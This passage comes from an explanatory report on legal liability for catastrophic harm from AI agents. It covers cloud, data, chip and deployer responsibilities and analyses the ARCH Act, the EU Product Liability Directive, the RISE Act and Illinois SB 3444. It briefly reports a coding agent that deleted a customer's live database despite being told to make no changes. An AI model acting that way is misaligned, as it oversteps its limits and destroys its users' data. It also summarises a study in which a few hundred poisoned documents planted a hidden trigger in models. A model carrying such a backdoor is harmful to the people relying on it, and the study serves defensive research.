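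Shavell points out that a minimum-capital rule can exclude a company that could pay for the expected harm but not for an actual disaster. In the example, the precautions and the remaining expected harm come to $61 million a year. A $10 billion capital requirement would exclude a developer that could comfortably pay $61 million a year but had less than $10 billion in capital.

Faure and Vanden Borre explain that a 2007 law makes nuclear suppliers in the United States contribute, without being sued, to the American share of an international fund for certain accidents abroad. A similar charge on cloud providers would raise money for victims, but it would encourage monitoring only if providers that monitored well were charged less.

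### What each company can do

Besides insurance, Shavell suggests extending liability to others who have assets at stake and can control the party that causes the harm. Cloud providers come closest to meeting both conditions. They know who is paying, how many chips each customer uses and how much data leaves the data center, and they can cut off a customer's access.

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry after The Guardian reported that the military was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on its servers. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content. The case shows that a provider can act against even an important customer, though Microsoft did so only after a newspaper told it what to look for.

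Encryption will probably further limit what the cloud provider can see. Nvidia's recent data center chips can process a customer's work without letting the owner of the machines read it. This protects a developer's model from a dishonest employee at the cloud company, but it also makes misuse harder for the company to notice. The company could still see unusual traffic, such as thousands of copies of the grid agent contacting control systems at once.

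Data suppliers have much less to lose, and less control than their place in the chain suggests. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a frontier model has. But the result suggests that, to prevent such an attack, a careful supplier would have to find a few hundred bad documents among many millions.

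A supplier that pays people to write training examples can verify their identities and record who wrote what. But much of a model's training data comes from public websites, where there is no seller who could agree by contract to check it, so the developer has to check that data itself.

Chip makers have the assets to pay damages but almost no control over their chips after the sale. Nvidia states in its standard notices that its products are not designed for uses in which a failure could be expected to cause injury or property damage, which puts the responsibility on the buyer. In August 2025 the company publicly rejected building remote "kill switches" into its chips. Later that year, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software that could show which country a chip was in. The software would help catch smugglers but would do nothing about a legal customer whose agent gave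 the wrong commands.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious safeguard, a second processor sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, which would check whether the chip's use followed agreed rules. If someone built this cheaply, the chip safeguards in the table could become worth buying. At $15 million a year, they would prevent $20 million of harm, and immunity for chip makers would then begin to have a cost. Until then, exempting chip makers from liability seems to lose very little.

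Deployers usually have the most direct control, because they decide whether the agent can operate a live switch or only recommend an action to an engineer. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer told it to make no changes. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, which no cloud provider or chip maker could have done.

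Developers already use contracts to require care from deployers. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, without human review. The software company in the example would break this rule if it skipped human approval. OpenAI could close the company's account if it discovered the violation.

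### Precautions that the developer can't check

The calculations so far assume that a developer gets the precautions it pays for. If it can't tell whether the cloud provider is monitoring, the provider can take the payment, skip the monitoring and save $5 million. Accidents are so rare that the developer might not discover this for decades.

The developer could instead write a contract that makes the cloud provider pay toward the damages after an accident. The provider would monitor if it stood to lose at least $2.5 billion, because 0.2% of that is $5 million. The software company would need to have about $2.7 billion at stake and the data supplier about $3.3 billion, but these two could rarely pay that much. The developer couldn't collect more than their assets, so contracts can't solve the judgment-proof problem when the companies that must take care are poor.

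A large cloud provider could pay $2.5 billion, but its usual terms shift liability to the customer. Amazon's standard cloud agreement makes the customer cover third-party claims arising from the customer's use of the service. It also limits Amazon's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months and excludes indirect losses. Even without the exclusion, a developer would have to spend $2.5 billion a year on Amazon's cloud before Amazon faced enough liability to have sufficient reason to monitor.

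The largest developers do spend that much, and they negotiate their own terms, which are mostly secret. They might get a better clause, but they would have to ask a supplier to take on a risk the law had just freed it from. A law that banned indemnity clauses could remove that option.

Inspection is cheaper than a multibillion-dollar promise. If the developer checked at random and had a one-in-five chance each year of catching a provider that skipped the monitoring, a penalty of just over $25 million would be enough to deter this. Random checks suit data because the developer can test what it receives. Human approval is harder to check because the developer sees the requests that a deployer's agent sends to the model but not whether a person approved the resulting command. Logs would help, but an employee who approves hundreds of commands a day may stop reading the commands. Even written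 inspection rules may fail, as Total's did with the Erika.

### Sellers too strong to bargain with

A supplier with few competitors could demand a high price for its precaution, but this alone would not prevent a deal. If the developer had $10 billion at stake, a dominant cloud provider could charge up to $20 million for monitoring that cost it $5 million, and the developer would still buy it. The provider's power would change who got the money but not the number of accidents.

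A developer with less at stake would pay less for precautions. With $5 billion of insurance, monitoring is worth only $10 million to the developer, so if the provider insisted on $12 million, the developer would refuse and the monitoring would not happen. The data checks would also be lost if they cost more than $1.5 million, the most the insured developer would pay for them.

A more likely problem is that the supplier won't sell the precaution at any price. A cloud provider might fear that monitoring one customer would alarm the others, or that it would be blamed for ignoring warning signs it had seen. Or it might offer everyone the same standard terms. A developer that depended on the provider for computing power could not credibly threaten to leave.

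Liability would change that negotiation. A cloud provider that shared the cost of an accident would itself want the monitoring, and its market power would help it impose conditions on the developer. Channeling is more likely to remove a supplier's precautions the more powerful the supplier is, so leaving powerful suppliers liable would be more useful.

Small deployers have the opposite problem, because the developer sets the contract terms. The developer can easily add a clause requiring human approval to its standard contract, but it might hesitate to enforce the clause if strict rules drove customers to a rival.

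### Companies that fill several roles

Bargaining problems disappear inside a single company. If Google, for example, were solely liable and could pay $10 billion, it would order its own cloud staff to monitor its model. It would still need contracts with outside deployers, which control the most valuable precaution in this example.

The result reverses if the group puts its model business in a subsidiary with $2 billion. The subsidiary would value monitoring at $4 million and decline to pay the $5 million it costs. The parent, as a cloud provider, would be immune and could also decline to pay, even though it owned both the model and the machines. Such a group could be better protected than it would be without channeling, which is another reason to extend the developer's liability to its parent company.

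Partial ownership has weaker effects. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft, one of its cloud providers, held about 27% of the company. If a developer could pay the full $10 billion, a cloud provider with a 27% share would indirectly bear $2.7 billion of the loss. Monitoring would be worth $5.4 million to the provider, slightly more than it costs. If the developer had only $2 billion, both companies would have less incentive to improve safety. The provider would lose at most $540 million through its shares, and monitoring would be worth about $1.1 million to it.

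Suppliers may also compete with the developers they serve. In October 2025, Google agreed to supply Anthropic, a rival in AI models, with up to a million of its chips. Anthropic might reasonably object to a competitor closely monitoring its training runs. An outside auditor could do the monitoring instead, but a supplier immune from liability would have no reason of its own to pay for it.

### How much the agent is used

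All the precautions so far concern how carefully companies act, but the risk also depends on how much they do. An agent that controls switches for 100 utilities can fail in more places than one that controls them for ten.

Suppose the software company has 100 utilities as customers and each adds equally to the risk. With all three precautions in place, the expected harm is $47 million a year, or $470,000 per utility. A utility that would save only $300,000 a year by using the agent should not use it. A developer liable for the full $10 billion would have to recover its expected losses through its prices. If those prices reflected the risk at each utility, this utility would face an extra charge of $470,000 and would not buy the agent.

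The developer with $5 billion of insurance would pass on only $235,000 per utility, so this customer would go ahead. Insurance large enough to secure all three precautions can therefore still lead to too much use. The outcome is worse with the uninsured developer with $2 billion, which buys no precautions. The harm then comes to $1 million per utility, and the developer would pass on only $200,000.

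Strict liability is supposed to prevent this. Faure and Vanden Borre favor it for nuclear operators because it gives them a reason both to be careful and to limit their activity, whereas negligence lets a careful company do as much as it likes. But they assume that only the injurer can influence the risk. A developer can influence the use of its model only through the prices and conditions it sets for others.

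Developers mostly charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so a customer pays the same for a page of poetry as for a page of switching commands. To charge more for dangerous uses, the developer would have to know what each agent controls, and deployers would have a reason to play down the risks. An open model has no usage price to adjust.

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied the closely related problem of buyers who injure someone else with a product. They found that if the users can pay, the law should hold them liable instead of the manufacturer. If users are alike and can't pay in full, the most efficient rule makes the manufacturer cover only the part they can't afford. The results are less clear when users differ, because a manufacturer that charges everyone the same price makes careful users pay for the harm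 dangerous ones cause.

Their rule would work better for the grid agent than exclusive developer liability. A large utility that was liable for the $10 billion and could pay it would insist on human approval, and would know better than any developer whether the agent was worth the risk. If the deployer were a small software company with $50 million, the developer would cover nearly everything, much as under channeling, but the deployer would lose its own money first.

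## The ARCH Act, which makes developers strictly liable and preserves other claims

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make the developer the easiest company to sue while leaving a careless deployer liable for its own mistakes. It is a model bill, a draft that any American state could adopt after filling in its name and adjusting the bracketed figures. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published it in July 2026 with a two-page summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

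### What the bill covers

Section 3 treats harm as catastrophic if an AI model causes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Some existing frontier AI laws have lower casualty thresholds. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper gives their thresholds as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A chemical attack that killed 60 people and did little other harm would meet those thresholds but not the ARCH Act's.

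The grid accident would qualify because the bill uses the federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems so vital that losing them would debilitate the country. The bill sets no minimum loss for this category and does not define "significant", so a court might have to decide whether a four-hour blackout in one city was enough.

Deaths and injuries from all of one developer's models over twelve months can also be added together to reach the threshold. If 99 people died in separate accidents in a year, their families would have to prove negligence or a defect. The hundredth death would apparently make the developer strictly liable for all of them, though the first family might have sued and lost by then. The bill names no official to keep count. Trout's proposal has a similar problem, but it matters less under the ARCH Act, because a family that guessed wrong about the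 threshold would keep its ordinary claims against everyone.

Only a frontier developer can be liable under the Act. A frontier developer is a company that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model and has used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps) in a training run. A frontier model is any model, regardless of the compute used to train it, that can work in at least two areas of human thought and could cause harm on the scale the Act covers. A company that has done one training run above the threshold could therefore be liable for its smaller models too, while a company that has never done one would not be liable under the Act, even for an equally dangerous model.

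The definition also covers anyone who controls the developer through day-to-day authority over building or releasing models. This makes it harder, but not impossible, for a parent company to avoid liability by putting its model business in a subsidiary with few assets. A parent that ran the subsidiary's research would be liable, but one that supplied the money and left the managers alone could claim the Act's exclusion for passive investors.

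### Strict liability along the chain of development

Section 5 declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, so a developer is liable for catastrophic harm no matter how careful it was. The developer cannot argue that the model acted on its own. Courts rarely treat distribution as abnormally dangerous, so the declaration would change the law considerably.

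The institute's main argument is that victims can't prove a design choice was careless when they can't get the developer's records, a difficulty that Kierans and colleagues also describe. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness. But the cold-store owner would still have to prove that the model caused the blackout, rather than the software company's code or an engineer's mistake, and the developer might hold the logs that could show this. The ARCH Act doesn't require anyone to keep those logs. A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would make developers keep logs and test results for six years, and would let a court assume that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer.

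The declaration that frontier development is ultra-hazardous may apply more broadly than the institute intends. The institute's summary limits it to development that causes catastrophic harm, but the bill's text does not, and section 8 preserves common-law claims. The common law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities even when the accident is small. The owner of one burned-out transformer could therefore argue that the declaration makes the developer strictly liable for a $2 million loss. To limit the declaration to harms above the bill's thresholds, a legislature would need to add a sentence saying so.

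Frontier developers in the "chain of development" are jointly and severally liable. The chain includes the developer of the base model and any that released its weights or later fine-tuned it. Suppose one frontier company trained the base model and another trained it further to run machinery, and a jury attributes 30% of a $10 billion grid accident to the first company and 70% to the second. If the second has only $2 billion, the first must pay $8 billion, which is $5 billion more than its share.

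This gives victims another source of payment, but they also have to litigate against another defendant. A developer can escape the chain of liability if its contribution was too remote for any reasonable jury to consider it a cause, so the companies would dispute their roles during the victims' case. Nuclear law mostly avoids this dispute because a license or written contract identifies the operator.

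The chain also includes distillation, training one model on another's answers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with its models. If a copy made this way caused a catastrophe, OpenAI could be in the chain, and it could be the only company strictly liable if the copier had never done a training run above the threshold. A court might well find OpenAI's role too remote, but the text contains no exception for copying without permission.

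### Liability for released weights

For five years after release, section 5(d) makes a developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or its derivatives. Casper expects most catastrophic AI-enabled terrorism to involve open models or poorly protected closed ones. A developer can take precautions only before it publishes the weights, so it makes sense to attach liability to the decision to publish.

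Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a framework from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that would not hold the original developer responsible for a low-risk open model that thousands of people have copied and altered. The framework is based on medieval English animal law and compares such a model to a fox, which nobody owned and people largely tolerated. The ARCH Act would leave small harms from such a model to ordinary law but hold the company that released it responsible for a catastrophe.

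The five-year limit presumably exists so that companies' liability for old models eventually ends. It has little to do with control, since a developer has no more control over published weights on the first day than in the sixth year. The limit also contrasts oddly with section 5(b), which makes a developer liable for all catastrophic harm from a frontier model, with no time limit or foreseeability test. If 5(d) replaces that rule for published weights, a developer faces less liability for publishing a model's weights than for keeping control of them. If 5(d) only extends the rule to derived models, the developer remains liable for the original indefinitely. The institute's summary fits the first reading better, but the text is ambiguous.

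The bill doesn't mention stolen weights. A developer whose weights are stolen has not released them, so the general rule in 5(b) would probably apply, much as a nuclear operator stays liable for stolen fuel.

### Who is exempt, and from what

Section 6 exempts everyone except the developers in the chain from liability under the Act. It lists deployers, integrators (companies that build a model into their own products), distributors, cloud and other infrastructure providers, suppliers of data and software tools, end users, and universities. The software company in the grid example is an integrator, so the cold-store owner could not sue it under the Act. A small company that stripped the safeguards from an open model would also be exempt, while the company that published the weights would be liable for the foreseeable harm.

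To qualify for the exemption, a company must not be a developer in the chain, or such a developer's parent, subsidiary or affiliate under common day-to-day management. Google would therefore be exempt if an Anthropic model running in its data center caused the accident, but not if its own model did. Cloud providers must also not "direct or materially shape" the model's training, evaluation or release, and a similar condition applies to data suppliers.

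Microsoft allegedly approved the release of GPT-4o through a joint safety board, which is the kind of conduct that might fail this condition. But failing it may change little, because section 5 makes only frontier developers liable. A cloud provider that interfered in a release would be strictly liable only if it counted as a frontier developer itself, as Google almost certainly would.

Section 6(c) preserves the exempt parties' liability under any other law, and section 8 preserves every other claim that state law allows, including negligence and product liability. In a single lawsuit, the cold-store owner could sue the developer under the Act, the software company for skipping human approval and the cloud provider for ignoring signs of misuse. The exemption protects the software company and the cloud provider only from the Act's new liability, which section 5 doesn't impose on them anyway.

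### Partial channeling

The ARCH Act is therefore a partial form of channeling. Victims can sue the developer without proving fault, but other companies keep all the liability they have now. The nuclear systems give much more protection to companies other than the plant operator.

| | Paris Convention | Price-Anderson Act | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom victims can sue | The operator | Anyone | Developers under the Act, anyone else under ordinary law |
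| Who pays if a supplier is careless | The operator | The operator's cover | The developer, the supplier or both |
| Compulsory cover | At least €700m for most reactors | $500m per large-reactor site, plus charges on all owners | None |
| Cap on liability | Optional, at €700m or more | About $16bn | None |
| Recovery from a careless supplier | Only if a contract provides for it | Usually none for the public's losses | Probably a share, under ordinary law |

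The ARCH Act keeps the part of the nuclear bargain that helped victims most, an easy first claim against the developer, but loses most of the savings on legal costs and insurance. A well-advised victim would often sue the software company too, in case the developer ran out of money or persuaded the court that the harm fell below the thresholds. The Act allows six years to sue after an injury is discovered, but many states allow only two or three for negligence, so a victim who waited to see whether the developer could pay might lose the other claims.

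A legislature could fix this without giving anyone full immunity. Under Austria's nuclear law, a supplier can get out of a case by proving that the operator can pay. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* reports that the AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would similarly let deployers seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent. The ARCH Act has no such provision.

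Deployers would also still need their own liability insurance, so one flaw in a model could trigger thousands of their policies as well as the developer's. Some of these policies might become cheaper because victims would mostly pursue the developer, but insurers would probably want evidence of that first. But deployers and cloud providers would keep the incentives to take care that immunity would remove.

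A state that also passed the companion bill would undo much of the channeling. That bill makes distributors, including companies that host a model, and deployers jointly and severally liable if a defective model causes harm and their own conduct was a proximate cause, even if they weren't careless. The software company could be exempt from strict liability under one of the institute's bills and owe the full $10 billion under the other. The summary of the companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), states that liability falls only on frontier developers, but adds a few lines later that distributors and deployers can be liable too.

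### The ban on indemnity clauses

Section 7(c) voids any contract term that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act. The institute argues that developers use their contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model.

The ban most helps companies like the grid agent's seller. Suppose the seller is worth $50 million and has promised to cover the developer's liability. Without the ban, the developer could take everything the seller owned after a $10 billion accident, even if a hidden flaw in the model was entirely to blame. This would ruin a careful company and recover only 0.5% of the developer's loss.

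The ban on indemnities does more harm when the partner is rich. In the worked example, a promise to pay $2.5 billion after an accident would have given a cloud provider enough reason to monitor its machines, and section 7(c) would void that promise. The developer could still inspect the provider, charge a fixed penalty for a missed precaution or switch providers. It could perhaps sue a deployer for breaking a promise to have a person approve each dangerous command, but if it claimed the whole $10 billion, a court might treat the claim as a disguised indemnity. A narrower ban could permit indemnities from partners that broke a specific safety promise. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress consider only "some limitations" on developers' use of indemnities.

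Under ordinary law in many states, the developer could probably also claim contribution from a careless partner, whose liability sections 6(c) and 8 preserve. The software company would object that section 5 mentions contribution only among developers. If the developer won, it would recover a share from a careless partner and nothing from a careful one, which seems fairer than an indemnity that applies regardless of care. The nuclear treaties, by contrast, mostly leave recovery to contracts.

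The ban also works in only one direction, so a cloud provider can still require the developer to indemnify it, as Amazon's standard terms do. If the cold-store owner won a negligence suit against the provider, the developer might have to reimburse the provider. Suppliers with strong bargaining power could therefore recreate a kind of economic channeling by contract, though it would protect them only while the developer could pay.

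Section 7(c) has a more serious drafting problem. Read literally, it would void the developer's own insurance against a catastrophe, because a liability insurer is not a frontier developer and its policy is a promise to indemnify and defend the customer. A court would probably reject that reading because the bill aims to protect downstream companies, but an insurer facing a $500 million claim would have a strong incentive to argue for it. Many state laws that ban indemnity clauses in construction contracts expressly exempt insurance. The companion bill avoids the problem by banning indemnities only from companies in the model's "value chain".

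### Unlimited liability without insurance

The bill does not include a liability cap, compulsory insurance, a compensation fund or a government guarantee. Japan's nuclear law also sets no cap, but it requires financial cover and provides for state aid. If an AI developer went bankrupt under the ARCH Act, its victims would share its remaining assets and then have to prove fault against someone else to recover the rest.

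A developer that meets the compute threshold isn't necessarily rich. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 paired the same 10²⁶ figure with a training cost of $100 million, and a company that can raise that much may have far less than $1 billion, the point at which property damage counts as catastrophic. Unlimited liability gives such a company little more reason to be careful than the risk of bankruptcy already does. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer with $5 billion would still take only the basic safety measures.

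According to the institute's summary, one failure could do more harm than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". This may explain why the bill doesn't require insurance, but it is a weak reason for the omission. A policy covering part of the loss would still compensate some victims and give the insurer a reason to inspect the developer.

Unlike the Paris Convention, the bill also doesn't list the kinds of loss that victims can claim for, so it is unclear whether a shop that lost only a day's sales would have a case. The state's attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if critical infrastructure is involved. Because the Act requires no fault, even a developer that had taken every precaution could apparently owe a penalty on top of the damages.

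### Reception

As of late 2026, news coverage had not reported any legislature taking up the ARCH Act, and no company or trade group appears to have supported or opposed it by name. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but these cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In December 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a different proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026), which would require independent testing before anyone used an advanced system and ban the most dangerous ones.

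The idea behind section 5 has attracted more support than the bill itself. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that some risk to computer networks would remain however careful developers were, which is the usual reason for strict liability. But he suggests that the hosting provider and the user could be jointly liable, whereas the ARCH Act exempts both. *Product liability*, a New York Times editorial reprinted by DT Next, argues that legislatures can hold AI companies to a higher standard than current law does, and cites nuclear plants as an example of strict liability. Neither article argues for exempting suppliers.

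Mark Geistfeld, a critic of strict liability and one of the legal scholars drafting the American Law Institute's text on AI, warns in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) of a "perfection tax" under product liability law. If a developer adds a filter to block harmful content and the filter fails once, the failure counts as a malfunction and makes the developer strictly liable, so the developer is penalized for adding the filter. This objection is weaker against the ARCH Act, because the developer would be liable for a catastrophe with or without the filter and gains by preventing one. But careful companies would still pay for accidents that nobody could have prevented, which might deter some of them from useful work.

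The industry's reaction to milder bills suggests that it would resist this one. In 2025 trade groups opposed California's and New York's bills on safety plans, and the Software & Information Industry Association argued that California's could stifle development without making AI much safer, as Homeland Security Newswire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws* reports. OpenAI later supported an Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability for catastrophes, while Anthropic opposed it, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Anthropic might still oppose strict liability.

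Congress may be a greater obstacle than the industry. A House draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A law that declares such development abnormally dangerous would be an obvious target. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Ordinary negligence law isn't aimed at AI, so it would be more likely to survive. Victims would then lose the strict liability claim that section 5 adds but keep the claims that section 8 preserves.

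## Laws and bills that spread liability or shield the developer

The European Union lets injured people sue most of the companies that contributed to a defective AI product. In the United States, several recent bills would protect the developer, leaving victims to sue whoever used the model. Another bill would make the developer liable first and some deployers liable as a backup.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

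The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law that made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It defines software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. US courts have not settled whether software is a product. The directive's recitals (its explanatory introduction) treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

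Victims can sue the company that made the finished product and the maker of a defective component. Components include "related services", which are digital services the product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the traffic data in a navigation system. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market also counts as a manufacturer, which would cover many fine-tuners. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, victims can also sue its importer and its authorized representative in the EU. A retailer is liable only if nobody can identify a liable company based in the EU and the retailer fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. The recitals call this last rule "channelling", and it steers claims away from some companies even though the law spreads liability widely.

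Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and one that pays can pursue the others under national law. Neither a contract nor a national law may limit what the injured person can recover. EU countries may not adopt stricter or looser rules than the directive's unless it allows them to. A country therefore could not cap a developer's liability for these claims, or exempt the company that built the model into a product. The directive does not apply to nuclear accidents covered by the nuclear liability treaties. Exclusive liability for AI developers would need a similar exception, which only the EU could make.

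The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its product is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. It is less clear whether a large company that gives away a model's weights would qualify. The recitals count software as commercial if the supplier charges for it, or takes personal data in exchange and uses that data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. They also describe open-source licenses as letting anyone run, change and redistribute the software. Meta's license for its Llama models restricts some users, so Meta would have trouble relying on the exemption.

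The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. An older AI model stays under the 1985 rules until someone substantially modifies it, for example through a major update. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

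### Five patients and a medicine dispenser

Suppose a German company sells a home medicine dispenser that uses an American developer's model to read prescriptions. The model misreads decimal points, and five people end up in the hospital with combined losses of €2 million. The developer supplies the model through an Irish subsidiary and has appointed an authorized representative in the EU.

The patients can sue the German company, which is liable for its own product and for a defective component it chose to build in. They can also sue the developer as the component's maker, the Irish subsidiary as its importer, and the representative. A retailer can avoid liability by naming the German company.

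Upstream suppliers would mostly escape liability. The cloud provider would be liable only if its service counted as a component and was defective, and machines that ran the model correctly were not defective. The same applies to the chip maker. According to the recitals, information is not a product, so a company that supplied misleading training text would probably escape liability too.

The patients have much less to prove than they would in an American negligence suit. If they present a plausible claim, the court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if a defendant refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patients need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was likely to have caused the harm. They don't have to explain how the model works. A dispenser that released ten times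 the prescribed dose might also count as an obvious malfunction, and the court would then presume that it was defective.

Injured people can collect the full amount from one defendant. If the German company pays the €2 million and a court attributes 70% of the responsibility to the model, the company can recover €1.4 million from the developer and bear the other €600,000 itself. But the ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person. The developer's contract may cap what it owes a business customer, so the German company could pay nearly everything.

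The directive expressly lets a small software supplier and the product's manufacturer agree that the manufacturer will not seek recourse against the supplier. The German company could argue that this implies a large developer may not make such an agreement, but the argument might fail because the directive otherwise leaves recourse to national law.

If the German company went bankrupt with €500,000 left for the patients, they could collect the remaining €1.5 million from the developer. The developer's resulting claim against the bankrupt company would be worth almost nothing.

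The developer has two main defenses. It can prove that the fault lay in the dispenser's design, for instance because the German company sent the model blurred photographs of the prescriptions. It can also prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often can't predict how a model will behave. However, according to the recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior, and EU countries may remove the defense for some kinds of product. Courts will have to decide how these fit together.

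The directive's biggest gap is that only individuals have a right to compensation, and they can't claim for property they use exclusively for work, for professional data or for purely financial losses. After the grid accident, the families of patients who died could sue the software company and the developer, and households could claim for spoiled food. The utilities could not claim for their transformers, and the cold-store owner could not claim for its stock. They would have to rely on contracts or on national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

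### The RISE Act, which leaves professionals liable

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), or RISE Act, on 12 June 2025. VentureBeat (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a transparency requirement. The bill would make developers immune from civil liability for errors their products make when a "learned professional", such as a government-licensed doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses those products to serve a client.

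In return, a developer would have to publish a model card, describing the product's training data, tests, uses and limits, and a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape its behavior. It could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures. After discovering a serious new failure, it would have 30 days to update these documents, and would lose its immunity for later harm caused by a missed update.

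The immunity would cover carelessness, even if a reasonable developer could have foreseen the harm, but not recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator argues that the bill does not grant blanket immunity and that professionals would keep their duty to check the system's output. That duty is reasonable when the professional can check. A lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites, but a radiologist may have no independent way to test a model that finds tumors too faint for people to see.

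If the radiologist reasonably trusted the tool, she was not negligent, and the bill would not make her strictly liable. The patient would have no claim against her or the developer. The immunity also covers claims by people who are not the professional's clients. If an engineer used a faulty AI tool to check a bridge and the bridge collapsed, the injured drivers could sue the engineer but not the developer.

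The bill defines a developer to include any company that sells an AI product under its own name, so a deployer could sometimes be immune as well. It probably would not cover the grid accident, because an agent that throws switches on its own is not a tool that a licensed professional uses with independent judgment.

The RISE Act has made no visible progress. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no co-sponsors. In June 2026, PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still listed the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee, half a year after its intended effective date.

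### The Illinois bill on critical harms

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), or SB 3444, in February 2026. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. It defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, and either someone must have created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model must have acted with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

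A developer would not be liable for such harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its risk assessments. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice for AI models or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. The bill would apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing, and would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

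If a careless developer's model caused an accident that killed 99 people and injured nobody else, the victims' families could sue for negligence, but they could lose that claim if one more person died. The ARCH Act also has a threshold of 100 deaths, but it makes the developer strictly liable when that threshold is met.

The wording could also discourage human oversight. In the grid example, the agent's commands would count as critical harm only if no person had meaningfully intervened. If the software company had an employee approve each dangerous command, the developer could lose its immunity and face an ordinary negligence suit. The bill would therefore give the developer a reason not to ask for human approval, which was the most valuable precaution in the worked example. Without that approval, the developer could be immune while the software company, which is not a developer under the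 bill, remained liable for $10 billion with $50 million in assets.

Critics objected mostly to the liability shield. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, who said that 90% of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question as he described it was broader than the bill, which keeps liability for recklessness, so the figure probably overstates opposition to the bill. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require safety and child protection plans and make developers liable for certain harms to children.

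SB 3444 seems to have stalled, as the experts expected. In April, *Bill Status for SB 3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) showed no action after the bill went to a Senate committee on 18 February. The committee's deadline was 24 April, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Illinois instead enacted a different bill, SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to have annual independent safety audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

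### Federal limits on state law

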